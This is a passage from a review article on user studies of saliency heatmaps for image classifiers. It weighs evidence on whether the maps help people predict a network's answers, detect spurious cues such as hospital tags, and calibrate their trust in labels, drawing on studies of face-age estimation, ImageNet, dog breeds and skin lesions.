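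Much of the loss came from mistakes between things that look alike, where accuracy in the second experiment fell from 84 to 66 per cent with heatmaps. When the other options are random, these questions are easy without an explanation because usually only one of the five options resembles the photograph. Workers who second-guess the obvious answer after studying five maps are therefore more likely to do worse than better. Accuracy also fell, from 59 to 41 per cent, for mistakes that Shen and Huang attributed to context, such as the label "shower curtain" for a bathroom without one. This is more surprising because a heatmap should reveal reliance on context, but the result rests on only 18 photographs. Workers did slightly better with maps when the network had named another object in the picture or judged by only part of the object, though the difference was not significant.

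Shen and Huang suggest that the overall result may have arisen because the maps didn't capture the network's behaviour well enough, because a heatmap is the wrong format, or because the methods work badly on photographs that the classifier gets wrong. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also can't rule out that a single map would have helped on its own, because workers saw all five together.

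### Two tasks where maps helped and one where they didn't

The largest of these studies suggests that the answer depends on the task. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, collected data from 1,150 online workers and analysed the 723 who passed their checks. Each worker studied five photographs with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones, and went through this cycle three times. Some workers saw maps with the examples, but nobody saw any during the tests. The usefulness of a method after $K$ examples is a ratio:

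$$\text{Utility}_K = \frac{\text{accuracy of people who learned with maps}}{\text{accuracy of people who learned without maps}}$$

A value above 1 means the maps helped. Colin and colleagues combined the values from the three tests into one score for each method and task.

The first task repeated the husky and wolf experiment from the LIME paper, with a network that judged by the background. The network was right about only half of the photographs, so a worker who identified the animal would do no better than chance at predicting its answers. In the second task, the network told two plant families apart by their leaves, which laypeople can't do from leaf shape. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which a standard ImageNet network often confused. In each task, one extra group saw pictures that marked the visually striking parts of each photograph and were made without using the network.

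| What people saw with the examples | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

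An asterisk marks a significant improvement over learning without maps. By the last test of the husky task, workers who had learned with Grad-CAM predicted 84.1 per cent of the network's answers, compared with 62.9 per cent for those without maps. The gain was much larger than in the experiment with cats and horses. This experiment is also better evidence than the original husky study, because it includes a group without maps and measures what people could predict instead of asking whether they trusted the network. The unrelated pictures didn't help, so the gain wasn't simply due to having something extra to look at.

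No method was best on every task. Grad-CAM did best on the husky task but didn't help significantly with leaves, while the plain gradient did the reverse. This may be because Grad-CAM's coarse heatmaps can point out a snowy background but not the veins or edge of a leaf. No method helped on the fox task, which was the most like ordinary use, in which a generally good network makes mistakes and nobody has planted a reason for them.

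### Good scores and useful maps

Researchers could skip most of these experiments if automatic scores could identify the maps that help people. Colin and colleagues compared the usefulness of each method with its deletion score, a common measure of faithfulness. The relation was weak and possibly negative. Some of the methods that helped least in the wolf and leaf tasks had among the best deletion scores. A good deletion score is therefore no evidence that a map will help anyone, though faithfulness may still matter, since deletion is a doubtful measure of it.

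Colin and colleagues then looked for a better predictor of how useful the maps would be. They estimated the maps' complexity from how well a standard image format could compress them. Simpler maps were clearly more useful in the husky task, but complexity didn't explain why the maps failed with foxes. The similarity of the highlighted regions was a better predictor. They cut out the regions that the maps highlighted for each of the two classes and compared them using an existing measure of visual similarity. The more alike the regions looked, the less the maps helped, and for the foxes they looked very much alike. If a network distinguishes two animals by their ears, someone who sees highlighted ears in both still doesn't know whether it uses their width or their pointedness. These measurements fit the conceptual objection that a heatmap shows where the network finds its evidence but not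 what that evidence is. The correlation covers only three tasks, so it supports the explanation without proving it.

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared trust ratings, people's performance and automatic scores. The study had 166 or 168 participants (the paper gives both figures), all graduates in information or communication technology, and each saw maps from only one method. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants studied three photographs with maps, then estimated how often the network was right about that class and predicted which of six further photographs it would label correctly. At the end, they rated their trust and their satisfaction with the explanations.

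| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the classifier, from 1 to 5 | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Average error in the estimated accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Best result among seven automatic scores | 2 times | 4 times | once |

Grad-CAM users estimated the network's accuracy significantly better than the other two groups, and they made significantly fewer wrong predictions than LIME users. Guided backpropagation had the best automatic scores, as it had in some earlier tests, although scrambling the network's weights barely changes its maps. Neither trust nor satisfaction differed significantly between the groups, so Grad-CAM users did not trust the network significantly more than guided backpropagation users did.

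Kares and colleagues also checked whether maps with better scores led to better estimates of accuracy. For some methods, this held for deletion and for a score for how much of the relevance falls inside the box around the object. For other scores, the relationship was reversed. Among LIME's maps, for example, better insertion scores went with larger errors.

Grad-CAM's advantage may be partly due to presentation. Its colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, whereas LIME's photograph was faint and the guided backpropagation maps had none. The original photograph always appeared directly above the map, but participants still had to match the two by eye. More importantly, the study had no group without maps, so it can rank the three methods but can't show that any of them helped. All three groups had error rates of 37 to 40 per cent, only moderately better than a coin toss, but rated their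 satisfaction with the explanations at nearly 4 out of 5.

The ranking may also depend on the type of photograph. *Interpretability is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2024) describes an experiment in which people classified photographs with everything hidden except the areas a heatmap method marked as most relevant. The areas chosen by Grad-CAM were easy to interpret for indoor scenes and landscapes but not for objects. XRAI, a method that highlights connected regions, showed the opposite pattern. This task measures whether people recognise the highlighted areas, which is only a first step towards understanding the network.

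User studies are expensive, and some researchers hope to replace part of them with simulated users. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, gave 14 language models that accept images the tasks from five earlier studies. In one of these studies, health workers had used explanations in the form of importance scores, rules and summaries of the data to improve a classifier. Twelve of the 14 models tended to rank these explanations as the human results did, but the agreement was statistically significant for only five. That study didn't test heatmaps, so it remains open whether such models could stand in for people who look at them.

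### Showing what happens when parts are missing

In one experiment, a richer display helped people much more than an ordinary heatmap. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) tested their structured attention graphs on 60 engineering students in *One Explanation is Not Enough*. A graph shows each region that is sufficient for the label, with arrows to copies that have one more patch removed, and gives the network's confidence for each copy. Each student saw either a graph, a Grad-CAM map or a map from I-GOS, a method that builds on integrated gradients. They also saw two copies of the photograph with different parts covered, and had to decide which one the network would more confidently assign to the original class.

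Students with graphs averaged 8.6 correct answers out of 10. Those with Grad-CAM heatmaps averaged 5.3 and those with I-GOS heatmaps 5.4, hardly more than the five expected from guessing. Students with graphs were also more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, whereas students with heatmaps were equally confident in both. The graphs took longer to read. In a follow-up with 40 more students, scores fell when Shitole and colleagues removed either the graph structure or the feature that let students click to highlight the relevant parts of the graph.

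The questions suited the graphs unusually well, because a graph lists the network's confidence for partly covered versions of a photograph, and the students had to compare two other covered versions of the same photograph. So the result doesn't show that they could predict the network's answer for a different bird. But the near-chance scores with ordinary heatmaps are striking, because a heatmap is supposed to rank the parts of a photograph by importance, and the students only had to judge which parts, when covered, would lower the network's confidence most.

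### Captions on cabs and cucumbers

Finding a network's faults looks easier than predicting its answer for every new photograph, because the user only has to notice that it relies on something it shouldn't. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, the TCAV paper, includes a direct test of this. Kim and colleagues trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed at the bottom. In one training set the word always matched the class, and in others a random word replaced it with some probability. A network could learn to use the caption, the image or both. To find out which, the researchers tested the networks on photographs without captions, where a network that relied on captions would do badly.

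They then showed 50 online workers integrated gradients and SmoothGrad maps from two of the networks, one trained with captions that always matched the picture and one with random captions. For each class, a worker saw four photographs with maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Workers gave the higher rating to the one that mattered more only 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. They were about as likely to feel very confident when wrong as when right.

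Some of these errors were false alarms. Both networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, even the one whose captions always matched, but workers who saw that network's maps judged the caption more important. This may be partly because printed letters have sharp edges, which can light up in such maps even when the network has learned nothing about them. Workers could not have protected themselves by comparing the two methods, because whenever one method's maps led them to the right answer, the other's did not.

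The experiment was meant to show the advantages of TCAV, whose scores closely matched the results of the test without captions. The comparison favored TCAV, because the researchers gave it the two candidate concepts and read its scores directly, while the workers had to interpret pictures. The result is still evidence against heatmaps, because the workers also knew both candidates and only had to choose between them.

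### Planted faults

Heatmaps may be better at revealing some faults than others. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted several kinds of fault in networks and checked whether the maps changed in a recognisable way. For the first fault, they placed every bird in the training photographs against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it was 97 per cent accurate at sorting pictures of sky and bamboo that contained no animals.

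The maps did emphasise the background. Adebayo and colleagues compared them with a reference based on the map of the background alone, using the structural similarity index, on which 1 means identical. The 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. With a simpler reference, which marked the whole background and left out the animal, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. VarGrad, the best method on the first reference, scored only 0.075 on the second, so the scores depend heavily on which map the tester treats as correct.

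The maps did not, however, help people find wrong labels in the training data. The researchers flipped 10 per cent of the labels, so that some dogs were labelled as birds. They then compared the map of a mislabelled photograph with the map from a network that had learned the correct label for it. The similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, too high for anyone to pick out the mislabelled photographs. The maps may still have been faithful, because a network can rely on the same part of a photograph whether it has learned to label the dog as a dog or as a bird, and a heatmap doesn't show which label it learned.

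Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sold classifiers of dog breeds. The testers saw photographs, the network's labels and maps from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. The median ratings were as follows:

| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
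|---|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Testers firmly rejected the network trained on wrong labels, but mostly because they could see that its answers were wrong. They were less sure about the network that relied on the background. Most said its maps did not highlight the part they expected, yet some still recommended it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models from such maps. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the median rating of the network that relied on the background fell by two points with two of the three methods. But every tester saw maps, so the study can't show how much of that fall the maps caused.

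*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) reports a more favourable result for automatic scores. The researchers planted a spurious cue in a network in a similar way, and their own tests of faithfulness favoured a variant of integrated gradients that averages over noisy copies of the input. They report that this agrees with the debugging test and conclude that such scores can help users choose a method. This may hold for a known type of fault, but agreement between two tests of a map is weaker evidence than a person finding the fault, as the testers' hesitation over the background showed.

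### Faults nobody has mentioned

In all these tests, the experimenters knew what they had planted, but a real user often doesn't know what fault to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the images. To study her situation, they trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and planted a cue in a single class, either a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

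They needed to be certain that a network had actually learned the cue. So they took images that the network did not assign to the class with the cue, call it $c$, added the cue and counted how often the label changed to $c$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\text{label with cue} = c \;\big|\; \text{label without cue} \neq c\big)$$

A network counted as faulty if the score was above 0.85 and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class. The researchers could then compare maps from the two kinds of network to answer separate questions:

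| Question | Maps that they compared |
|---|---|
| Can a map confirm a cue that the user suspects? | The faulty network's map of an image with the cue, and an ideal map that marks only the cue |
| Would a map make an unsuspecting user suspicious? | The faulty and the normal network's maps of an image without the cue |
| Could a map raise a false alarm? | The normal and the faulty network's maps of an image with the cue |

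The maps could reveal a network's reliance on a tag or stripes if the user knew what to look for, but they were less effective for blur. They gave no conclusive sign of a fault when the user didn't know the cue and saw only images without it. They were also prone to false alarms, because they could highlight a cue that the normal network didn't use.

An experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, was even less favourable. They rated whether a classifier of dog breeds was ready for use, and some were warned about possible spurious cues. They saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV results, the training images that most influenced the answer, or only the network's labels. None of the explanations helped unwarned people detect that the classifier relied on spurious cues, and only TCAV helped those who were warned, and only when the cues were visible. SmoothGrad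 maps therefore didn't help even people who had been warned, although the comparison of maps had suggested that they might.

This result seems to conflict with the husky task, in which maps clearly helped people learn that a network relied on the background. But Colin's workers practised on the same two classes and saw the network's answers as they did so, and snow or grass filled much of each photograph. The other participants gave an overall verdict on a network, so they had to decide both what it relied on and whether that mattered. The experiments with captions, quality testers and unknown cues also used only methods that score single pixels. None of them included Grad-CAM, which had helped most in the husky task, though SmoothGrad had also helped there. Together, these studies show that success in one setting doesn't carry over to the next, but they don't rule out that some heatmaps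 can help people find faults.

### A visible cue that someone already suspects

Heatmaps are still best supported as a way to find faults. The evidence includes the largest gain in any of the prediction studies and the discovery of faults that nobody had planted, such as the copyright tag on the horse photographs. In its review of earlier work, *Interpretability is in the Eye of the Beholder* also cites Balayn and colleagues (2022) as evidence that heatmaps may help users detect bugs and biases. In the successful cases, the cue was visible and had a definite place in the image, and someone had a reason to look for it or many maps to look through.

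Whether heatmaps reveal a fault can depend on which images a person inspects. Suppose a network adds 10 to the score for "arthritis" if an X-ray contains a hospital tag, and otherwise judges by the bones. On an X-ray without the tag, a map of what each region contributed is identical to the map of a network that judges only by the bones, so it cannot reveal the fault. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag, so a person who inspected ten maps at random would have an 89 per cent chance of seeing at least one tagged photograph. If only one photograph in 100 had a tag, the chance would be 10 per cent. Someone who suspects the tag can pick out the images that contain it.

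A definite place matters because the viewer has to recognise the cue from its position. If the map highlights a corner with a tag in it, the viewer can easily guess that the network relies on the tag. If the network relies on blur, the map may highlight the background, but the viewer will probably think of the trees or the sky before she thinks of blur. Overall brightness has no position. People can miss even a cue with a clear position if they don't expect it, as they missed the blue padding around the aeroplanes until a computer had sorted the maps.

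Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise users who suspect that a classifier relies on a visible cue to compute maps for images that contain the cue, and for the class associated with it. A map for another class, or for an image without the cue, may look normal.

But a user who follows this advice is prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and accept evidence for what one already believes. She expects the tag to matter, so she looks for colour on it. Since the maps of a normal network can also highlight a tag, she may find what she expected in a network that doesn't use it. The same bias can hide a real fault, since she has little reason to look further once a map highlights what she expected. She can't rely on her confidence to catch either mistake, because workers who misread the caption maps felt about as sure as those who read them correctly.

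The spurious score avoids this problem because it measures the network's answers rather than anyone's impression of a heatmap. The engineer can paste the tag onto 100 X-rays that the network classifies as healthy. If 90 of the answers change to "arthritis", the network relies on the tag, even if the heatmap only faintly colours that corner. If only three change, any highlight on the tag was probably a false alarm.

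## Do heatmaps improve lay users' decisions and trust?

Most people who use an image classifier never look for its faults. They see a photograph and a label, perhaps with a heatmap, and decide whether to accept the label. Three numbers describe how well this goes. Let $p$ be the share of labels that are right, $a$ the share of right labels that the user accepts, and $b$ the share of wrong labels that she accepts. The share of labels she judges correctly is then

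$$J = p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)$$

Suppose heatmaps make her more willing to accept any label, so that $a$ and $b$ both rise by 0.1. $J$ changes by $0.1\,(2p-1)$. With a classifier that is right 80 per cent of the time, she judges 6 more labels in 100 correctly, although she is no better at telling right labels from wrong ones. With a classifier that is right a third of the time, she judges about 3 fewer correctly. So users' decisions can get better or worse just because they trust the classifier more. Their trust in individual labels becomes better calibrated only if the gap between $a$ and $b$ widens.

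### Guessing ages from faces

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) had 1,058 online workers guess ages from photographs of faces. They chose this task because people and networks are both fairly good at it but often disagree. They randomly assigned about 83 workers to each group and paid the best performers double.

Some workers saw only the face and others also saw the network's guess. Three further groups saw the guess with a heatmap:

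- The real maps came from integrated gradients and mostly marked the eyes, lines on the face, and the area around the nose and mouth.
- The "spurious" maps came from a second network, which the researchers had trained on photographs whose background brightness depended on the person's age. These maps often marked the background as well as the face.
- The random maps were blobs near the edge of the photograph and had nothing to do with any network.

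The guess always came from the good network, so only the map differed between these three groups.

| What workers saw besides the face | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 |
| The network's guess | 8.4 |
| The guess and a real map | 8.0 |
| The guess and a spurious map | 8.5 |
| The guess and a random map | 8.7 |
| The guess, presented as coming from a teammate called Pat | 8.0 |
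| The range of the network's three top guesses | 8.0 |

Seeing the network's guess helped workers, but they did little better than the network alone, which was off by 8.5 years on average. Adding any of the maps made no significant difference. Giving the network a name and a picture, which reveals nothing about how it works, did as well as the real map. In a survey afterwards, workers described studying the highlighted wrinkles, but this evidently didn't make their guesses more accurate.

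Chu and colleagues measured trust as the gap in years between a worker's age guess and the network's. Neither spurious nor random maps significantly widened this gap, even where the network's guess was poor. Workers also rated how reasonable the explanations seemed on a scale up to 7, giving averages of 5.37 for real maps, 5.05 for spurious ones and 4.71 for random ones. Some workers did notice the problem, including one who wrote that the network had done a poor job of recognising faces but went along with it because "the ages sound mostly correct".

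The trial doesn't rule out a moderate effect. According to the confidence intervals, random maps could have moved workers' guesses up to 1.48 years further from the network's. Distance is also a rough measure of trust, because a worker who would have guessed 41 anyway looks trusting when the network's guess is 42. Doubting the guess because of a faulty map would have been a mistake, since the map didn't belong to the network that made the guess, but the workers couldn't know this. To them, the network seemed to be estimating a man's age from the wall behind him. They still relied on it about as much as other workers did, and heatmaps can't calibrate trust if people see signs of bad reasoning and don't respond to them.

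### Accepting or rejecting a label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people whether a network's labels were right, which tests the choice between accepting and rejecting directly. Half of them judged everyday ImageNet photographs and half judged breeds of dog. Everyone saw the label, the network's confidence in it, a short definition of the class and three sample photographs of it. One group saw nothing else. The others also saw one of the following:

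- a Grad-CAM map;
- a map from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that keeps the network's confidence highest;
- a map from a program that marks the most prominent object without consulting the classifier;
- the three training photographs from the predicted class that were most similar to the test photograph, as measured inside the network (its "nearest neighbours").

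The researchers had also tried the plain gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP in a pilot study, but dropped them because the maps were too noisy to be useful.

| Shown with the label and confidence | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Prominent object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
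| Nearest neighbours | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with nearest neighbours than with Grad-CAM, and their results didn't differ significantly among the three kinds of heatmap. Whether a heatmap came from the classifier or from a program that ignored the classifier made no measurable difference. On dog images, people did significantly worse with extremal perturbation or nearest neighbours than with no explanation.

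These scores are low partly because only a third of the test photographs had the right label. The network had mislabelled another third without any interference, and the researchers had slightly altered the rest to make it fail. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67 per cent, better than any group managed on dogs. With $p = 1/3$, a score below two thirds means that $b$ is more than half of $a$. For example, if the Grad-CAM group accepted 80 per cent of the right dog labels, they must have accepted about 49 per cent of the wrong ones.

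Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how people would do in ordinary use. They left out the altered photographs and sorted the rest into six categories, according to whether the label was right and how misleading the network's confidence was. They then weighted people's accuracy $J_k$ in each category by how often such photographs occur:

$$J = \sum_{k=1}^{6} f_k\, J_k$$

where $f_k$ is the frequency of category $k$. For comparison, they let a computer accept every label above a fixed confidence level and reject the others. On ImageNet, the computer made the right decision for 80.79 per cent of photographs. People who saw the label and confidence reached 84.79 per cent, and people who also saw a heatmap reached up to 88.77 per cent.

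This is the study's most favourable result for heatmaps, but the maps that ignored the classifier also beat the computer by about 6 points or more, so at least part of the gain did not come from explaining the network. Higher trust could also account for some of it. The network was right about 73 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs, so if people became 10 points more likely to accept any label, right or wrong, their accuracy would rise by almost 5 points. The advantage disappeared with the dog breeds, which most people know little about. The computer alone reached 81.14 per cent, and people did worse with or without a heatmap.

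The usual scores for how well a heatmap locates the object (the pointing game and two measures of overlap with annotators' boxes) correlated poorly with how well people did.

*HIVE* (2021), short for "Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations", reports experiments with nearly 1,000 people and a wider range of explanations. It covers Grad-CAM and three kinds of network with built-in explanations. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of a photograph, ProtoPNet compares parts of a photograph with learned prototypes, and ProtoTree arranges such comparisons in a decision tree. The explanations led people to trust the networks' predictions even when these were wrong ($b$ was too high). They also weren't distinct enough for people to tell right predictions from wrong ones (the gap between $a$ and $b$ was too small).

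Critics of heatmaps had proposed prototypes as an alternative. Prototypes may explain a network more faithfully, but they can still persuade people of a wrong answer. For example, when a network mistakes one sparrow for another, its explanation can still show a prototype with a similar head.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) disputes whether the experiments treated prototypes fairly, because participants saw them sorted by class and without similarity values, whereas many of these networks compare a photograph with prototypes of all classes and weigh them by similarity. It also argues that fine-grained ratings of vague qualities are unreliable. The first objection doesn't apply to Grad-CAM, but it is a good reason to be cautious about the results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, since a user who saw a low similarity value might have rejected the label.

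### Explanations that make sense to people

People may trust an explanation because it matches how they would recognise the object themselves. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, tested this with 60 students and a simulated classifier of cats and dogs. They drew red boxes on the photographs by hand instead of computing heatmaps. "Strong" explanations marked eyes, ears, snouts or paws, and "weak" ones marked the background or nondescript patches of fur. A third of the students saw no boxes. Independently of the boxes, the classifier was right 95 per cent of the time for half of the students and 70 per cent for the others.

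Each student judged whether the classifier's label was right for each of 40 photographs. This is easy with cats and dogs, so the students had good evidence of the classifier's accuracy. They then predicted whether it would correctly classify each of 50 new photographs, and finally estimated its accuracy as a percentage.

Students who had seen weak explanations expected significantly fewer correct labels on the new photographs than either of the other groups. They also gave significantly lower final estimates of the classifier's accuracy than students without explanations. Since students without explanations already estimated the accuracy fairly well, the weak explanations made trust less accurate as well as lower. Strong explanations had no detectable effect on either measure compared with no explanations.

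Nourani and colleagues point out that a weak explanation might still be faithful. If so, the students would have been right to be suspicious of the classifier on photographs with other backgrounds, though they underestimated it on new photographs similar to the old ones.

This finding differs from the result of the trial with faces, where faulty maps hardly mattered, perhaps because the two experiments measured different things. Chu and colleagues measured whether workers followed a particular guess, while Nourani and colleagues measured what students expected of the system in future. The students also had to rate how well every explanation fitted its label, so they couldn't ignore the boxes. People may form a low opinion of a system from its explanations and still follow its advice when they have no better information.

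Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, tried to produce maps that people find more trustworthy by changing the network instead of the attribution method. They compared three versions of a network:

1. one with ordinary training;
2. one with adversarial training, which means that it also learned from images altered to mislead it;
3. one with adversarial training and an extra step that blurs the feature maps inside the network.

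They then showed plain gradient maps from all three to 65 graduate students, who were not typical lay users because they had at least a year's experience in computer vision. The students rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
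|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust in the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Accuracy on clothing images | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy on small colour photographs | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

The students preferred the maps from the third network. In a direct comparison, 58 per cent chose these maps as the easiest to understand, and students praised them for having little noise and matching the object. However, the network with ordinary training, whose maps they trusted least, was about 10 percentage points more accurate on unaltered images than the other two. A student who used these ratings to choose a network for such images would have picked a less accurate one.

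The ratings would be a better guide for someone who expects deliberate attacks. On colour photographs altered to mislead the network, the one with ordinary training was only 4.8 per cent accurate, compared with 54.3 and 53.9 per cent for the other two. But the students weren't told about attacks and didn't have to decide whether any label was right. Bhusal and colleagues therefore measured how trustworthy the maps looked, not whether they helped anyone trust the right network or label. In the Grad-CAM paper, online workers preferred the maps of the more accurate of two networks. The students had the opposite preference, which makes it more likely that people in both studies were judging how neat the maps looked.

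### Trust in a skin-lesion classifier

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) was designed to measure calibration itself, with hypotheses registered in advance. A broadly representative British sample of 418 people each assessed 15 predictions by a neural network that distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a score for how familiar the type of image was to the network, and a heatmap made with integrated gradients. After each case, participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its probable accuracy, each from 0 to 100. The 10% of participants who estimated accuracy best could earn a bonus.

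Five groups received different introductions. One saw no examples, and three saw the network's confident predictions, unconfident predictions or one of each. The fifth also learned that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could greatly change the prediction. Each participant received one of five sets of cases with different mixtures of right and wrong predictions. The researchers calculated calibration as the distance between a participant's ratings and a measure of the classifier's performance, such as its accuracy on the cases that participant had seen.

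Average trust over the 15 cases was 70 out of 100, close to the classifier's accuracy on them. But matching averages is a weak form of calibration, since someone could do it by rating every prediction 70, without knowing which ones are wrong.

Only the introduction that warned about the network's limitations reliably changed trust ratings for individual cases, and surprisingly, it raised them. People who received the warning reported an average trust of 73, compared with 67 for those who saw no examples. Admitting a weakness may have made the system seem more trustworthy, although this group had also seen more examples. Ratings didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases. Participants never learned the true diagnoses, so they had little chance to find out which ratings had been too high.

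The set of cases explained about 31 per cent of the variation in calibration on average for the ratings of individual cases, compared with 3 per cent for the introductions. Ventura and colleagues take this to mean that participants noticed differences in the quality of the predictions, but the same pattern could also arise if nobody noticed any. Suppose the classifier is right 60 per cent of the time in one set and 75 per cent in another, and everyone gives every case a 70. The ratings are then 10 points off in the first set and 5 points off in the second, so the set of cases explains all the variation in calibration. This explanation fits the figures fairly well, since the sets of cases explained only 6.4 per cent of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

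Participants also gave almost the same answers to the questions about trust, trustworthiness and accuracy, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.93. More importantly, every participant saw a heatmap with every case, so the study can show how well calibrated people's trust was when they had a heatmap, but not whether the heatmap improved or worsened that calibration.

### A review of 68 studies

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, collected 68 user studies from 52 publications. She included only studies that measured performance with maps computed from real networks, which excluded those that only collected trust ratings or used hand-drawn boxes. Of the 47 studies that had a comparison condition without explanations, 55.3 per cent found some benefit of heatmaps, 29.8 per cent found some harm, and 70.2 per cent found no effect on some measure or in some condition.

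These shares correspond to 26, 14 and 33 studies, which add up to 73 because many studies fall into more than one category. A study in which maps helped overall but did harm in one condition counts as showing both a benefit and a harm. The shares also don't measure how large the effects were. Müller warns against reading much into the shares and looks instead for the circumstances in which maps helped.

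The task made the biggest difference. In some studies, people had to work out what the classifier was doing, for example by predicting its answer or finding a fault. In others, they had to make a decision about the image, such as estimating a person's age. Heatmaps helped more often with the first kind of task, and it also mattered whether the classifier was right:

| Task | When maps usually helped | When they usually didn't |
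|---|---|---|
| Understanding the classifier | Its answer was wrong because it relied on the wrong part of the image | Its answer was right, or it had confused two classes that look alike |
| Judging the image | Its answer was right | Its answer was wrong |

A plausible reason for this reversal is that a highlight's usefulness depends on the task. A highlight in an odd place can warn a person that a classifier may fail. But if she is trying to identify what is in the picture, a highlight helps when it points to the feature that matters and misleads her when the classifier is wrong. Müller notes the same effect in visual inspection, such as luggage screening, where markers help inspectors when the system is right and make them miss things or raise false alarms when it is wrong.

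This pattern works against calibrated trust. In decisions about images, maps tended to fail when the label was wrong, which is when users most need help deciding whether to accept it. Several of the studies also found that maps increased people's agreement with the classifier without making their decisions more accurate. In one of the reviewed studies, Maehigashi and colleagues found that even well-placed maps could lead people to agree with a prediction whether or not it was correct. In another study, by Cau and colleagues, maps made people agree more often with the classifier's low-confidence predictions and less often with its high-confidence ones.

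The few benefits in ordinary classification mostly came from weak comparisons. In one *HIVE* task, people saw a photograph and four possible labels, each with its own map, and had to pick the correct label. The labels had names such as "class 1", so the maps were the only clue, and people did better than random guessing. This shows that the maps contain some information, but a real user would also see the class names.

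Heatmaps were more useful for teaching. In studies by Mac Aodha and colleagues and by Wang and Vasconcelos, people who learned to tell similar categories apart with heatmaps as feedback did better in a later test. Müller attributes this to the maps showing learners where to look, which they hadn't known. She suspects that people in the trial with faces knew where to look but not how to estimate age from features such as wrinkles.

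Even major distortions to the maps usually didn't reduce people's performance. Showing more than a single map did help. Of the 25 studies that compared plain heatmaps with richer or different explanations, 76 per cent found the plain maps inferior. The alternatives included several maps arranged in a tree, and maps combined with example images that indicate which concept the network has detected in the highlighted area. In every study that combined maps with concepts in this way, the combination did better than a plain map.

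That record probably makes the alternatives look better than they are because, as Müller points out, researchers often design such studies to show the advantages of their own new method. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, nearest neighbours gave the best results on ImageNet but did harm with dog breeds, perhaps because a few photographs of a similar-looking dog make a wrong breed look right. So it is too early to conclude that adding examples to a heatmap solves overreliance.

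The evidence in the review is uneven. Müller didn't exclude studies for poor methods, and of the 68 she included, only 52.9 per cent reported statistical analyses of how people performed. About half of the publications were mainly about a new technique, with a user study added. A small study that finds no difference may have had too few participants to detect one. Her more favourable conclusion about finding faults relies partly on the husky study and on Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, which support it less clearly than she suggests.

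The conclusion about decisions on images has firmer support because the trial with faces and the experiment with ImageNet and dog images both had control groups and reported statistical tests. But most of the evidence comes from laypeople looking at everyday objects. At least 61.8 per cent of the studies used lay participants, while only 8.8 per cent tested experts in the field the images came from.

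## Clinicians reading medical images with heatmaps

A radiologist knows what a collapsed lung looks like on an X-ray, so she can compare a heatmap with her own reading of the image. Most lay users can't do this with a dog breed or a skin lesion. If heatmaps can help anyone judge how much to trust a classifier, clinicians working in their own field are good candidates.

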